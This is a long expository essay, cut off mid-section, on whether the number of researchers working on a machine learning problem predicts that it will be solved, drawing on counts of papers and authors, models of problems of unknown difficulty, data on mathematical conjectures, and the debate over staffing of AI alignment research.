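# Does the number of researchers on a machine learning problem predict that it will be solved?

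## The argument and its terms

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a computer works out a rule from examples, whereas in older methods a programmer wrote the rule by hand. Its systems have well-known faults, such as stating falsehoods with confidence and misreading images that have been changed slightly. Thousands of researchers study these faults, and a common argument is that with so many people working on a problem, somebody will probably solve it.

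Two views compete with this one. The first is that headcount (the number of people working on a problem) is a poor predictor of whether the problem will be solved. The second is that general progress in AI removes particular faults, regardless of who is studying them.

### Training, test sets and benchmarks

A spam filter is a simple example of machine learning. An engineer collects 100,000 emails that people have marked as spam or as wanted mail, and sets 10,000 aside. The filter is a *model*, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. During *training*, software runs the other 90,000 emails through the model, compares each answer with the human label and adjusts the numbers to reduce errors. The engineer then scores the model on the 10,000 emails set aside, the *test set*, because a model can do well on its training emails by memorising them.

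A *benchmark* is a test set and scoring rule that many research groups share to compare results. A *language model* is a model trained on a very large collection of writing to predict the next piece of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are language models trained further to answer questions and follow instructions.

The test emails in the example come from the same pile as the training emails, but next year's spam will not. Researchers call a difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is used on a *distribution shift*. It is one reason a model can score well on a test and still do badly in use.

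### The argument in premises

In outline the argument runs as follows.

1. Many researchers are working on problem P.
2. Research effort produces progress.
3. Therefore someone will probably solve P.

The conclusion does not follow from the premises as stated. Premise 1 is about the number of researchers, but premise 2 is about research effort, the total work that goes into a problem, which can include computing power and AI systems that do research as well as human working years. The argument therefore works only if the number of researchers tracks research effort. Progress must also add up to a solution, and a field can make progress every year without solving its problem. For example, if each year's work removes a tenth of the remaining errors, about a third of the original errors are still there after ten years.

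People who make the argument often switch between four claims that need different evidence. The weakest is that headcount predicts a solution, meaning that problems with more researchers are more often solved eventually. This could be true even if most of the researchers contributed nothing, because people move towards problems that look close to being solved. It could also be false even if researchers are useful, because they leave a problem once it is solved, so hard problems are overrepresented among the crowded ones in any given year.

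If headcount *causes* solutions, rather than only predicting them, then the same problem would have taken longer to solve or stayed open with half the people. A correlation alone cannot establish this, especially in machine learning, where headcount, computing power and the general ability of models have all risen together.

One more researcher may add little even if the first hundred were essential, because the newcomer may repeat what somebody else is already doing. Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, an essay on negative results in machine learning, give the example of GoogLeNet and VGG, two image-recognition systems that separate teams developed in parallel. They consider duplicated successes a minor problem and worry more about duplicated failures, since researchers seldom publish methods that did not work, and other groups then use time and computing power trying them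 again. Even without duplication, an extra person may contribute less in a large field than in a small one. Cotton-Barratt argues that the expected benefits of work on a problem of unknown difficulty should often grow with the logarithm of the resources, in which case going from 10 researchers to 20 would add as much expected benefit as going from 1,000 to 2,000.

When many researchers work on a problem, some people also infer that it must be *tractable*, meaning roughly that a given percentage increase in effort would solve a fair share of it. The researchers did think the problem worth their time, but they may have chosen it for the funding, or for a convenient benchmark on which a small gain is enough for a paper.

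### Counting researchers

Nobody keeps a register of who works on which problem, so headcount is always an estimate. Analysts base it on the number of papers, the number of names on those papers, or the time people spend working on the problem.

Papers are the easiest to count. For example, *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared five subfields of AI using 106,622 papers from 13 leading conferences between 2000 and 2024. Such a count gives a paper from a three-year project the same weight as one from a two-week project, and it leaves out work that researchers published elsewhere or kept inside a company.

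Submissions to arXiv, a free online archive where scientists post papers before peer review, show that paper counts can grow at a very different rate from the number of researchers. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reported on the archive's behalf that it received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Monthly submissions nearly doubled between the last two dates, but this does not mean that the research workforce doubled in those two years.

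That reading has several problems. One is that arXiv also serves physics, mathematics and other sciences. Contaldi (2026), a physicist at Imperial College London, broke down the September 2026 total by subject and found that only about half of the papers had any computer science listing and about one in seven carried the archive's machine learning label. The growth rate also depends heavily on the label, even though many people would regard "machine learning" and "artificial intelligence" as one field. Between January 2022 and November 2025, papers under "machine learning" grew by about 18 percent a year, which doubles the count in about four years, while papers under "artificial intelligence" grew by about 47 percent a year, which doubles it in less than two.

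AI has also made papers quicker to produce. On October 1, 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers a month as a stopgap. Gault (2026) quotes arXiv's complaints about "thin papers of narrow scope", "salami" papers that slice one study into several articles, and a marked increase in AI-written papers. Submissions still reached a record 42,152 that October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The limit applies only to the submitter, so co-authors can take turns submitting, as the blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out the day after it took effect.

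It is hard to say how much AI inflates the count for machine learning in particular. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026), an analysis of 2.1 million preprints, found that scientists who started drafting with language models then posted 24 to 89 percent more papers, depending on field and background. The study dated adoption to the first month in which an author's abstract looked AI-assisted, and critics objected to this method. Authors are more likely to be flagged in a month when they post many papers, which can produce an apparent jump in output where there was none.

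*Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), which covers 1.1 million papers up to September 2024, estimated that AI-modified text was more common in crowded research areas and among people who post papers often. If so, paper counts are most inflated in the fields where people use them to argue that a solution is near. But Contaldi found that the sudden rise of 2026 was strongest in mathematics and absent from the archive's AI categories, which had already been growing steeply for years.

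Counting unique authors avoids some of this, because someone who posts ten papers is counted once. The number of papers equals the number of authors times the papers per author, divided by the authors per paper. Contaldi used this identity to break down the growth in mathematics, where monthly papers rose from 3,945 to 8,203 in a year. Two-thirds of the growth came from an increase in distinct authors, which is evidence against arXiv's explanation that a small number of people were flooding the site.

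The increase still doesn't show that mathematics gained that many mathematicians, because the monthly count of distinct authors also rises when existing authors post more often. Someone who goes from one paper a year to two, posted in different months, is counted in two months instead of one.

Counting authors by name introduces errors. Two people called Wei Zhang can be merged into one author, and this happens more often as the sample grows. Catalogues such as OpenAlex, a free database of scholarly work, try to distinguish such people, but *What It Costs to Trust a Source* (2026) assumes that someone must check their attributions, reject the wrong ones and add the papers they miss. Earlier work reviewed by Li and colleagues also found that author lists in computer science were getting longer, and a list gives the same weight to a colleague who commented on the draft as to the student who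 spent a year on the experiments.

The measure closest to effort is the full-time equivalent. UNESCO's *Goal 9*, which takes its definitions from an OECD manual, defines it as the hours actually spent on research in a period divided by the hours people conventionally work in that period. Two people who each spend half their time on a problem count as one full-time equivalent. Governments collect these figures through surveys that do not always cover businesses, a serious gap for machine learning because companies produce most of the significant models. The surveys also sort researchers by broad field of science, which is much too coarse to identify the people working on one fault in one kind of software.

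For a single problem or a small field, someone has to estimate the number of researchers by hand, and even a careful count could be off by a factor of two. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimated that technical AI safety, research on keeping AI systems from doing harm, had about 600 full-time equivalents. Its author listed 70 organisations and guessed the size of each from its team page, LinkedIn and its published work. Readers found one organisation listed twice, with 10 people in one row and 40 in the other. The method also missed staff at large companies who work on safety part of the time. For earlier years, it assumed that every organisation had always been its current size, so it counted 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010. One reader noticed that the figures for past years had risen since the previous edition and suggested that the current total might be 50 to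 100 percent too low. The author attributed the rise to a longer list of organisations and a change in the model.

Even an accurate count of researchers might cover the wrong people. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), a survey of methods for measuring the returns to research, uses the example of chess programs. One could count the people who work on the leading chess engines, or everyone who works on game-playing software, and in a young field the narrow count can grow far faster than the broad one because it starts from a lower base. Neither count includes the faster computers on which programmers test their ideas, or discoveries from neighbouring fields. The survey also quotes a group of economists who gave up on studying the falling price of light because electric generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all contributed to it, and no series of research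 inputs could cover them all.

Counts of papers and authors are often the only available measure of research effort on a single machine learning problem. They can distinguish a problem with fifty researchers from one with five thousand, but they cannot show that effort grew by 30 percent last year.

### Three senses of "solved"

"Solved" needs to be defined as carefully as the number of researchers. A problem is *solved on the benchmark* when models score at or near the ceiling of the standard test. It is *solved in use* when the failure is so rare in deployed systems that users do not need to plan for it. It is *solved with a guarantee*, a stricter standard, when a proof rules out the failure or the defence holds against an opponent who knows about the defence and adapts to it.

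A spam filter might catch 99.9 percent of the spam in an archive but do badly on this month's spam. It might work well in nearly every inbox but still fail against a determined sender who can keep trying new wordings until one gets through. A filter can also be guaranteed to stop spam and still be useless, as it would be if it rejected all mail.

Karl and colleagues describe a 2021 review of studies that proposed machine learning models to detect COVID-19 or predict its course. The reviewers found 2,212 studies, chose the 62 most promising after a quality screening, and judged that none of the models was of any clinical use. Machine learning papers tend to be accepted on their test scores, but the test set is often a random sample of the same data as the training examples, and patients at another hospital may differ from both. The case is also a problem for the argument from headcount, although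 the researchers who built the models had had less than a year.

### Four problems and four questions

Four much-studied problems allow a closer test of the argument.

*Adversarial robustness* is a model's ability to answer correctly even when someone alters the input to cause an error. For example, a few stickers on a stop sign might lead a car's vision system to read it as a speed limit sign. Researchers have written thousands of papers on attacks of this general kind.

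*Calibration* is agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a well-calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70 percent chance of rain on each of a hundred days, it rains on about seventy of them.

A *hallucination* is a false statement that a model presents as fact. For example, a chatbot asked for books on beekeeping might list a convincing title that no one ever wrote.

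A *spurious correlation* is a link between a feature and the right answer that holds in the training data but not in general. If nearly every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, the model may learn to detect grass and then fail to recognise a cow on a beach.

The same four questions apply to each case. The first is how much effort went in, which checks premise 1 as far as the counts allow. The second is how researchers measured success. This determines which sense of "solved" applies, and a change of measure partway through can look like progress or hide it. The third is what caused any gains. The rival explanations differ here, because the gains may have come from *dedicated work*, research aimed at the problem itself, or from a rise in *general capability*, the overall ability that raises a model's scores on many unrelated tests at once. The fourth is what remains unsolved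 on the benchmark, in practical use or under attack.

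## The case that more researchers make a solution likely

Kat Woods and Amber Dawn Ace applied the argument in 2022 to AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend. They were writing for researchers who had lost hope of solving it. They estimated that only about 150 people worked full-time on technical AI safety, up from about five ten years earlier. They argued that important discoveries usually follow decades of failed attempts by thousands of scientists, so it would have been surprising if so few people had already succeeded. They thought the field probably needed tens of thousands of researchers for several decades.

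If hardly anyone has tried to solve a problem, the lack of a solution is weak evidence that it is hard. The claim that tens of thousands of people would probably succeed is harder to defend, because the history of breakthroughs leaves out the problems that thousands of people worked on and failed to solve. Woods and Ace also pointed out that researchers are bad at judging how close they are to a solution. Wilbur Wright thought powered flight was fifty years away, two years before he helped build the first aeroplane. But people can also be too optimistic, so his mistake is better evidence that such predictions are unreliable than that solutions are closer than researchers think.

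The simplest reason to expect more from a larger group is that it can try more approaches. If each approach independently has a 1 percent chance of working, ten approaches have about a 10 percent chance of at least one success, and a hundred have about a 63 percent chance. The approaches have to be different, though, and Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied to Woods and Ace that large groups tend towards conformity. Nobody knows the chance that a single approach will work on an unsolved problem, which the calculation also requires.

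### A model for problems of unknown difficulty

In the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt models problems that people need to solve only once and whose difficulty they cannot estimate even to the nearest factor of ten. Examples include proving a theorem and designing an economical fusion reactor. Giving every child a laptop is also hard, but the model doesn't cover it because a planner could work out roughly what it would cost.

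Suppose that a problem stays unsolved until the total effort on it reaches a threshold *D*, at which point it is completely solved. Researchers do not know *D*, but they can name a smallest plausible value *x* and a largest plausible value *y*. Someone who is unsure even of the order of magnitude has little reason to think that *D* is more likely to lie between 1,000 and 2,000 researcher-years than between 10,000 and 20,000. The model therefore uses a log-uniform distribution, which gives every doubling between *x* and *y* the same probability.

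The chance of success by the time total effort reaches *z* is the fraction of the box that *z* has covered:

chance of success by *z* = log(*z*/*x*) / log(*y*/*x*)

For example, if *x* = 100 and *y* = 1,000,000 researcher-years, the box covers four tenfold steps (100 to 1,000, 1,000 to 10,000 and so on), each with a 25 percent chance of containing *D*. This passes Cotton-Barratt's rough test of ignorance, which is that no tenfold range should hold more than 30 percent of the probability. The box also covers about 13.3 doublings, so each doubling adds about 7.5 percentage points to the chance of success.

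A range this wide is plausible. *How hard a problem is alignment* (2026) roughly estimates that making steam engines safe took 15,000 to 30,000 person-years, and that rocketry took about 3.5 million up to the end of the Apollo programme. It puts the work on alignment so far at 3,600 to 27,000 person-years, with a midpoint near 10,000. The author got these figures by asking language models to do the research, and some of the models' ranges for alignment did not overlap, so the figures are reliable only to an order of magnitude at best.

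Now suppose researchers have spent 10,000 researcher-years on the example problem without solving it. They had a 50 percent chance of succeeding by this point. Their failure rules out the lower half of the box, so all the probability moves to the upper half, where there are 6.6 doublings left. The next doubling, to 20,000 researcher-years, therefore has about a 15 percent chance of success.

This chance rises as the effort approaches *y*, because in the model the problem is certain to be solved by then and fewer doublings remain in which that can happen. After 500,000 researcher-years without success, one doubling remains, and its chance of success is 100 percent. It is odd that continued failure should make success in the next doubling more likely, and this happens only because the model has a fixed upper limit.

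Someone who cannot name an upper limit on the difficulty can instead use a Pareto distribution, which has none. Cotton-Barratt derives it by assuming complete ignorance of the scale of the difficulty and then accounting for the effort that has already failed. After *z* units of effort without success, the chance that one more unit solves the problem is α/*z*, where α is larger for easier problems. Doubling the effort takes *z* more units, each with a chance of roughly α/*z*, so the *z* cancels out and the chance of success per doubling is always the same, exactly 1 − 2^(−α). The table uses α = 0.235 so that the two versions agree at 10,000 researcher-years.

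| Researcher-years spent without success | Doublings left in the box | Chance from the next doubling, box | Chance from the next doubling, Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.3 | 7.5% | 15% |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 10% | 15% |
| 10,000 | 6.6 | 15% | 15% |
| 100,000 | 3.3 | 30% | 15% |
| 500,000 | 1.0 | 100% | 15% |

The two versions differ most in the long run. If work continues from 10,000 to 1,000,000 researcher-years, the box model makes success certain, while the Pareto version leaves about a one in three chance that the problem is still unsolved.

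In the box model, the chance that one more researcher-year solves the problem falls from about 1 in 920 after 100 researcher-years to about 1 in 46,000 after 10,000.

The model also gives an estimate of how much additional researchers raise the chance of success. If a field has already put in 10,000 researcher-years and stays at 1,000 people, it will take ten years to double its total effort, and its chance of success in that decade is about 15 percent. With 2,000 people, total effort would reach 30,000 researcher-years in the same period, and the chance would be about 24 percent. The field would need 9,000 people to have an even chance within the decade. More researchers do help in this model, but a large number of them is not enough to make a solution probable, because the chance depends on how many there are compared with the effort that has already failed.

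The workforce's growth rate matters as well as its size. If the workforce stayed at 1,000 people, cumulative research effort would take another twenty years to double again after its next doubling. If the workforce grew by 10 percent a year, each doubling would take about seven years.

### How much tractability can vary

Funders and career advisers who have to choose between problems often score them on three factors.

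- *Importance* is the benefit from solving a given share of the problem.
- *Tractability*, as before, is the share that a given percentage increase in resources would solve.
- *Neglectedness* is the percentage increase in resources that one extra dollar or researcher-year represents. One researcher-year is a 1 percent increase for a problem that has had 100 and a 0.01 percent increase for one that has had 10,000.

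Multiplying the three gives the benefit per extra dollar or researcher-year.

Cotton-Barratt found that his model produces nearly the same formula. The value of an extra unit of effort is *B* × *k* / *z*, where *B* is the benefit of a solution (importance), *z* is the effort so far (so 1/*z* represents neglectedness) and *k* is tractability. In the box model, *k* equals *p* / ln(*y*/*z*), where *p* is the chance of success by the time effort reaches *y*. The logarithm keeps *k* within a fairly narrow range: if *y* is a million times the effort so far rather than ten times, *k* is still a sixth as large. Cotton-Barratt concluded that uncertainty about how much work remains would seldom change the value of working on a problem by much more than a factor of ten, unless a solution was impossible or clearly far out of reach.

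Thomas Kwa argued in 2022 that most problems worth considering fall within a hundredfold range of tractability. He was responding to people who accept that one cause is 300 times larger than another but suppose that it might also be 100 times less tractable. His baseline was a problem with a 10 percent chance of being solved by one doubling of resources. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, to reach the same 10 percent. He thought that most problems that are solvable in theory are more tractable than that, including starting a colony on Mars and proving the Riemann hypothesis. A problem ten times more tractable than the baseline would almost certainly be solved by one doubling, and people rarely come across important problems that easy.

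The top of Kwa's range comes from the fact that no chance can exceed 100 percent. The bottom depends on logarithmic returns and a guess about what a thousandfold increase in resources would achieve. One reader asked whether assuming logarithmic returns meant assuming the conclusion. Kwa replied that he had instead assumed that a problem's tractability changes little as more resources go into it, and had derived the similarity between different problems from this.

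A hundredfold range is narrow for a funder, compared with the differences in importance and neglectedness, but very wide for someone who wants to know whether a problem will be solved. If each doubling has a 1 percent chance of success, ten doublings have about a 10 percent chance. If each has a 10 percent chance, ten have about a 65 percent chance. Kwa's argument is a good reason not to write off a hard problem that few people have tried, but it does not show that a solution is likely.

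Kwa also listed exceptions. For some problems, researchers have no way to begin. Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Labs, said that he and his colleagues never worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity for this reason, although success would have guaranteed a Nobel Prize. The laws of physics may also rule out a solution.

In other cases returns are not logarithmic. Each hour spent clearing a heap of rubbish from a back garden removes about as much as the hour before. For a vaccine against a new disease, going from $1 million to $2 million achieves almost nothing if testing and distribution cost billions. The Global Priorities Project essay adds the case of a problem with a slow but reliable solution that would take, say, 100,000 units of effort. Someone might find a cleverer method earlier, but the chance of success rises sharply when effort reaches 100,000 units.

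### How long mathematical conjectures stay open

Kwa cited the history of mathematical conjectures as evidence for logarithmic returns. A conjecture is a statement that mathematicians suspect is true but have not proved. Conjectures suit the model well because it is clear when they were posed and when they were settled.

The model's prediction for conjectures depends on how effort grows. If total effort grows by a fixed percentage each year, it doubles at regular intervals. In the Pareto version, an open conjecture then has the same chance of being settled each year, however old it is, so the fraction still open should fall exponentially.

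*Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (Bergal, 2020) analysed conjectures that the research group AI Impacts had collected from Wikipedia in 2014 and whose status it had updated in 2020. Bergal used a Kaplan–Meier estimator, a method from medical statistics that uses the unsolved cases as well as the solved ones. An exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years fitted the data closely, so about 0.6 percent of the open conjectures were settled each year.

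Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, used a similar list of 144 conjectures, 60 settled and 84 open. Their best simple fit was a rate of 1 percent a year, but they had too little data to distinguish an exponential curve from several other shapes. They also warned that growth in the number of mathematicians, which they estimated at roughly 2 percent a year using world population as a proxy, largely hides the true distribution of time-to-proof.

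Combining these rates with a growth rate for effort gives the chance of a solution per doubling of effort. If effort grows 2 percent a year, it doubles about every 35 years, and the chance per doubling is 19 percent on Bergal's figures and 29 percent on Hisano and Sornette's. Effort in mathematics has probably grown faster than world population, however. According to *A Century of Science* (2017), the number of people publishing research in all subjects doubled every 11 years between 1900 and 2015. At that rate, the chances fall to 6 and 10 percent. The 15 percent in the worked example and Kwa's baseline of 10 percent are both within the overall range of 6 to 29 percent.

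This is weaker support than it looks, because the curve would also be exponential if every conjecture had a fixed chance of being settled each year, regardless of how many mathematicians there were. Hisano and Sornette also found that the number of conjectures had grown by about 2 percent a year, in line with their figure for mathematicians, so the number of mathematicians per conjecture may hardly have changed. If so, each conjecture received about the same effort every year, and the Pareto version predicts that one open for 100 years would have only a tenth of the yearly chance of being settled that one open for 10 years would have. The data show no such decline. Deciding between these explanations would require a record of how much work went into each conjecture, and none exists.

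The data count against the simplest version of the headcount argument, in which twice as many researchers solve a problem in half the time. Kang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time*, looked at 61 conjectures proved since 1960 and found no significant change in how long the proofs took, although the number of scientific publications grew exponentially. If the extra mathematicians had sped up proofs in proportion to their numbers, proof times should have fallen, unless the extra effort went into new conjectures. The study left out conjectures that were disproved or are still open, so it cannot show whether the share that mathematicians eventually settle has changed.

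All three lists consist of famous conjectures. A conjecture that a graduate student settles within a month seldom gets a name, and Hisano and Sornette thought their list was missing many that took up to a few decades to solve. Bergal added that the success rate may look too high if people are more likely to remember old conjectures that somebody solved, or too low if especially hard conjectures are more famous. The lists also predate recent AI results, such as the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that Fortune (2026) reported in July.

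Hisano and Sornette used their rate to forecast a 41 percent chance that P versus NP would be solved by 2024. P versus NP is a famous question about whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check. The forecast applied a 1 percent yearly rate to the 53 years from 1971, when Stephen Cook posed the question. But the problem was still open in 2012, and the same rate gives only about an 11 percent chance for the 12 years that remained. The problem was still unsolved at the end of 2024. It is easy to make the same mistake with any much-studied problem by counting past effort toward its chance of being solved, even though that effort failed.

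### Conditions for applying the model

Cotton-Barratt's figures assume that the problem is solvable, and he would scale them down by the chance that it is not. They also assume that researchers can recognise success, because the jump from 7.5 to 15 percent in the worked example comes from knowing that 10,000 researcher-years have failed. In mathematics it is usually clear whether an attempt has succeeded, because other mathematicians can check the proof. In machine learning a good test score can be mistaken for a solution, as happened with the COVID-19 models that turned out to have no clinical use.

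A single threshold also poorly describes a fault that shrinks gradually. Cotton-Barratt showed that when a problem consists of many smaller ones, returns can still be roughly logarithmic, so that each doubling of effort solves about as many of them as the one before. The difficulties have to span several orders of magnitude, and the easy problems must not be systematically more valuable than the hard ones. He modelled 100 imaginary problems, each 5 percent harder than the last, with researchers working on all of them in parallel. After 1,000 units of effort, an extra unit achieved about a quarter of what it had achieved after 200, compared with a fifth under exactly logarithmic returns. He expected the pattern to break down near the beginning and end of a field.

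Finally, the model counts every researcher-year as equal. Cotton-Barratt called this a simplification and did not expect a more realistic treatment to change the results much. That is reasonable if the wasted share of effort stays constant. If half of all work in a field always duplicates other work, doubling the total still doubles the useful half, so the next doubling has the same chance of solving the problem for a given range of useful effort. But if waste grows as the field gets more crowded, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the useful work, and the model overstates what the new researchers add.

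## The case that headcount says little about whether a problem will be solved

In a comment on Woods and Ace's essay, Oliver Habryka disputed that a field's progress depends much on how many people work in it. He wrote that a company with a hard technical problem picks its best people and supports them well, rather than putting 10,000 people on it. He thought it was easy to find efforts with thousands of people that achieved far less than a group of 20.

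Habryka expected a large field to become more conformist, because coordinating many people takes shared rules and because members discourage each other from taking risks when one person's mistake can hurt everybody. His example was COVID-19. Far more countries and research groups could have tried something new in 2020 than in any earlier pandemic, yet he saw less variety in how governments responded. He granted that scientists had probably innovated more than in earlier pandemics, so the example counts partly against his view.

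He also thought the hard part was aiming people at the right problem. He expected that if 10,000 people joined alignment research, they would chase measures of success that had little to do with alignment. He compared them to cognitive psychologists who pursued low p-values, which researchers commonly use to decide whether a result counts as a finding.

Others in the field have made similar complaints. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* put the number of alignment researchers at about 300, against perhaps 100,000 people making AI more capable, and said that hardly any of the 300 were working on the core difficulty. If one in ten were, the relevant headcount would be 30. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* said that the field relied on too few approaches. These are impressions from people in one small field, and nobody has measured either problem.

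Woods answered that cities produce more innovation than small towns because more people live close together. She argued that alignment had few research agendas, and that more people would add new ones and raise the odds that one was right. She was proposing hundreds of small organisations rather than one of 10,000 people, and she doubted that 150 researchers was the ideal number. Habryka replied that new groups were multiplying but that almost all their agendas were at least five years old. Woods suggested that this might instead be because researchers had become so pessimistic that every new idea looked bad to them, or because newcomers were deferring to senior people. She agreed that the field could not yet make good use of thousands of recruits.

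They also disagreed about whether start-ups were a fair comparison. Habryka thought that start-ups could scale because money gives them a rough measure of success, and he saw nothing equivalent in alignment. His objection is weaker for the many machine learning problems that have a benchmark to measure success. It still applies where the benchmark is a poor guide to the real problem, as it was for the COVID-19 models.

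Extra people also help less when the work has to happen in sequence. If ten teams follow different approaches that would each succeed after exactly 20 years, the first success comes no sooner than it would with one team. If each team instead has the same chance of success every year and would take 20 years on average, the first of the ten succeeds after about two years on average. Most research is probably somewhere in between, because a team can be lucky but can't skip every step.

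### Solved problems lose their researchers

Few people still work on recognising single handwritten digits, because models have been nearly perfect at it for years. A list of today's busiest research problems would leave it out, along with every other problem that researchers solved and then abandoned. Drawing conclusions about headcount from such a list would be a form of survivorship bias, because the list includes only the problems that people still work on.

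Imagine 100 problems, each with 1,000 researchers who stay until it is solved. Fifty are easy, with a 20 percent chance of a solution each year, and fifty are hard, with a 1 percent chance. At the start, the average chance of a solution in the coming year is 10.5 percent. After ten years, about 5 of the easy problems and 45 of the hard ones are still open, and their average chance is 3 percent. Someone who predicted the eleventh year's solution rate from headcount and the first year's results would overestimate it by a factor of more than three.

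The same bias can make large research communities look worse than they are. In this example they solved about half the problems, but a survey of the problems that are still crowded would find no successes.

Stories about famous projects are biased towards large efforts that succeeded. People who argue for large research efforts often mention the Apollo programme. They seldom mention the X-33 or the National Aero-Space Plane, two expensive American spaceplane projects that ended before either vehicle flew. A fair test would list problems when people first posed them and then follow every one, including those that researchers gave up on.

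### Researchers move towards progress

A correlation between headcount and progress can also arise because progress attracts people. Suppose a field has ten problems with 100 researchers each, and extra researchers make no difference. Two people find a method that solves most of one problem, and over the next three years 400 others switch to that problem to try the method on variations of it. It now has 500 researchers, and the other nine have about 55 each. The problem with the most researchers is then also the one with the most progress, even though the 400 arrived after the method was found.

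Checking the dates would reveal the mistake in this case, but not always, because researchers sometimes see a breakthrough coming and start working on the problem before it happens.

Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, studied how computer scientists change subject. They took 7.2 million English-language papers published between 1990 and 2025 from OpenAlex and sorted them into AI, theory and systems (subjects such as networks, databases and security). For 3.7 million authors with at least two papers, they labelled each active year with the area in which the author published most. They counted a migration whenever an author's label changed from one active year to the next.

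Of the 918,862 migrations identified, 54 percent ended in AI. At most 46 percent can have been departures from AI, so at least 70,000 more migrations led into the field than out of it. AI's share of computer science papers rose from 40 percent in 2017 to over 55 percent in 2025. Google researchers introduced the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2017.

This fits the idea that researchers follow success, but it is weak evidence that any particular breakthrough drew them in. AI gained more people than it lost in every year of the study, including the years before 2012, when the image-recognition system AlexNet set off the current boom in neural networks. The three areas are also broad, so a researcher who moves from calibration to hallucination doesn't count as a migrant. Someone who alternates between machine learning and network security papers can count as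 one every year.

Lu and colleagues also estimated who was most likely to move into AI. With other factors held at their averages, the chance peaked for people who had published more than about 82 percent of their peers had, and whose first paper had come out 31.8 years earlier. They call these people mid-career, although 30 years after a first paper is late in most careers. People who had spent a long time in their current area were less likely to move. The factors in the model explain only a small part of who moves.

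The same study has evidence on Habryka's worry about conformity. Lu and colleagues took the ten most distinctive words from each abstract and used the Gini coefficient to measure how unevenly researchers' attention was spread. The coefficient is 0 when every word is equally common and approaches 1 when a few words dominate. It barely changed from 1990 to 2017, then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 over the next eight years. Some of the later rise could come from authors using language models to write their abstracts, which may make the wording more alike, but that cannot explain why the rise began in 2017, when nobody was writing papers that way.

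They then counted new ideas, defining an idea as a noun that appears in at least ten papers in two consecutive years. New ideas became more common after AlexNet and again after the Transformer, then rarer each time. The number of ideas in use rose to a higher peak after each breakthrough and then fell, modestly after AlexNet and severely after the Transformer. Nouns are a crude measure of ideas, but counting phrases showed the same pattern. They also found it in structural biology, after a new form of electron microscopy and again after AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. The data since 2022 cover too short a period to show whether large language models have had the same effect.

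In their words, ten thousand researchers who converge on one approach "do not probe the frontier in ten thousand directions". If a hundred teams try independent approaches, each with a 1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63 percent. If the teams are instead split evenly among ten approaches, and teams using the same approach succeed or fail together, the chance is only about 10 percent.

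It is less clear that this narrowing has slowed progress. Lu and colleagues cite a 2023 finding that papers and patents have become less disruptive. A paper counts as disruptive if later papers cite it but not the work it built on. According to *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all*, Vincent Holst of Vrije Universiteit Brussel and his co-authors found that most of the decline disappeared when they corrected problems in the data. A team led by the business school INSEAD has since defended the original result.

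### Failure as evidence that a problem is hard

If 10,000 researcher-years have gone into a problem without solving it, that is some evidence that it has no solution. Under the model of unknown difficulty, the next doubling of effort has a 15 percent chance of success at this point, assuming the problem is solvable.

Suppose that at the outset there is an 80 percent chance that the problem is solvable. With the same range of difficulty as before (100 to 1,000,000 researcher-years), a solvable problem would still be open half of the time after 10,000 researcher-years. An unsolvable one would certainly be open. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

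chance that it is solvable = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2) = 0.67

The chance that the next doubling solves it is 67 percent of 15 percent, or about 10 percent.

The table repeats the calculation for other amounts of effort and for the Pareto version of the model.

| Researcher-years spent without success | Chance it is solvable, box | Chance from the next doubling, box | Chance it is solvable, Pareto | Chance from the next doubling, Pareto |
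|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80% | 6% | 80% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 75% | 7.5% | 70% | 11% |
| 10,000 | 67% | 10% | 58% | 9% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 15% | 44% | 7% |

In both versions, the chance that anyone will ever solve the problem falls as failures accumulate. The chance that the next doubling will succeed still rises in the box model, but in the Pareto version it now falls steadily instead of staying the same. That steady fall is closer to how most people react to a long record of failure.

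Two problems with the same headcount can therefore have very different chances of being solved. Suppose one problem has had 100 researcher-years of work and another has had 100,000, and 1,000 researchers then work on each for a year. Total effort on the first problem grows elevenfold, and the box model gives a 21 percent chance of a solution within the year. Total effort on the second grows by only 1 percent, and the chance is about 0.2 percent, roughly a hundredth as high.

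Past failure is weaker evidence that a problem is unsolvable if few of the researchers were seriously trying to solve it. If only a tenth of the 10,000 researcher-years went into serious attempts, then only 1,000 count, and the chance that the problem is solvable is 75 percent instead of 67. So the more truth there is in Habryka's complaint that researchers are badly aimed, the weaker the argument from past failure.

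Earlier failures are also weaker evidence when the tools change. Lu and colleagues point out that neural networks, which now dominate AI, were for decades a minority approach that most of the field dismissed. Anyone who treated that record as strong evidence against neural networks would have been wrong.

The calculation treats an unsolved problem as a complete failure, although researchers may have made part of the progress they need. *How hard a problem is alignment* guesses that the work on alignment is 10 to 20 percent done. If so, the years already spent produced part of the solution, and the lack of a finished one is weaker evidence that none exists.

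### How credit spreads researchers and crowds them

Headcount would be a better guide if researchers spread out sensibly across problems and methods. Philosophers of science have asked when the desire for credit leads researchers to do this.

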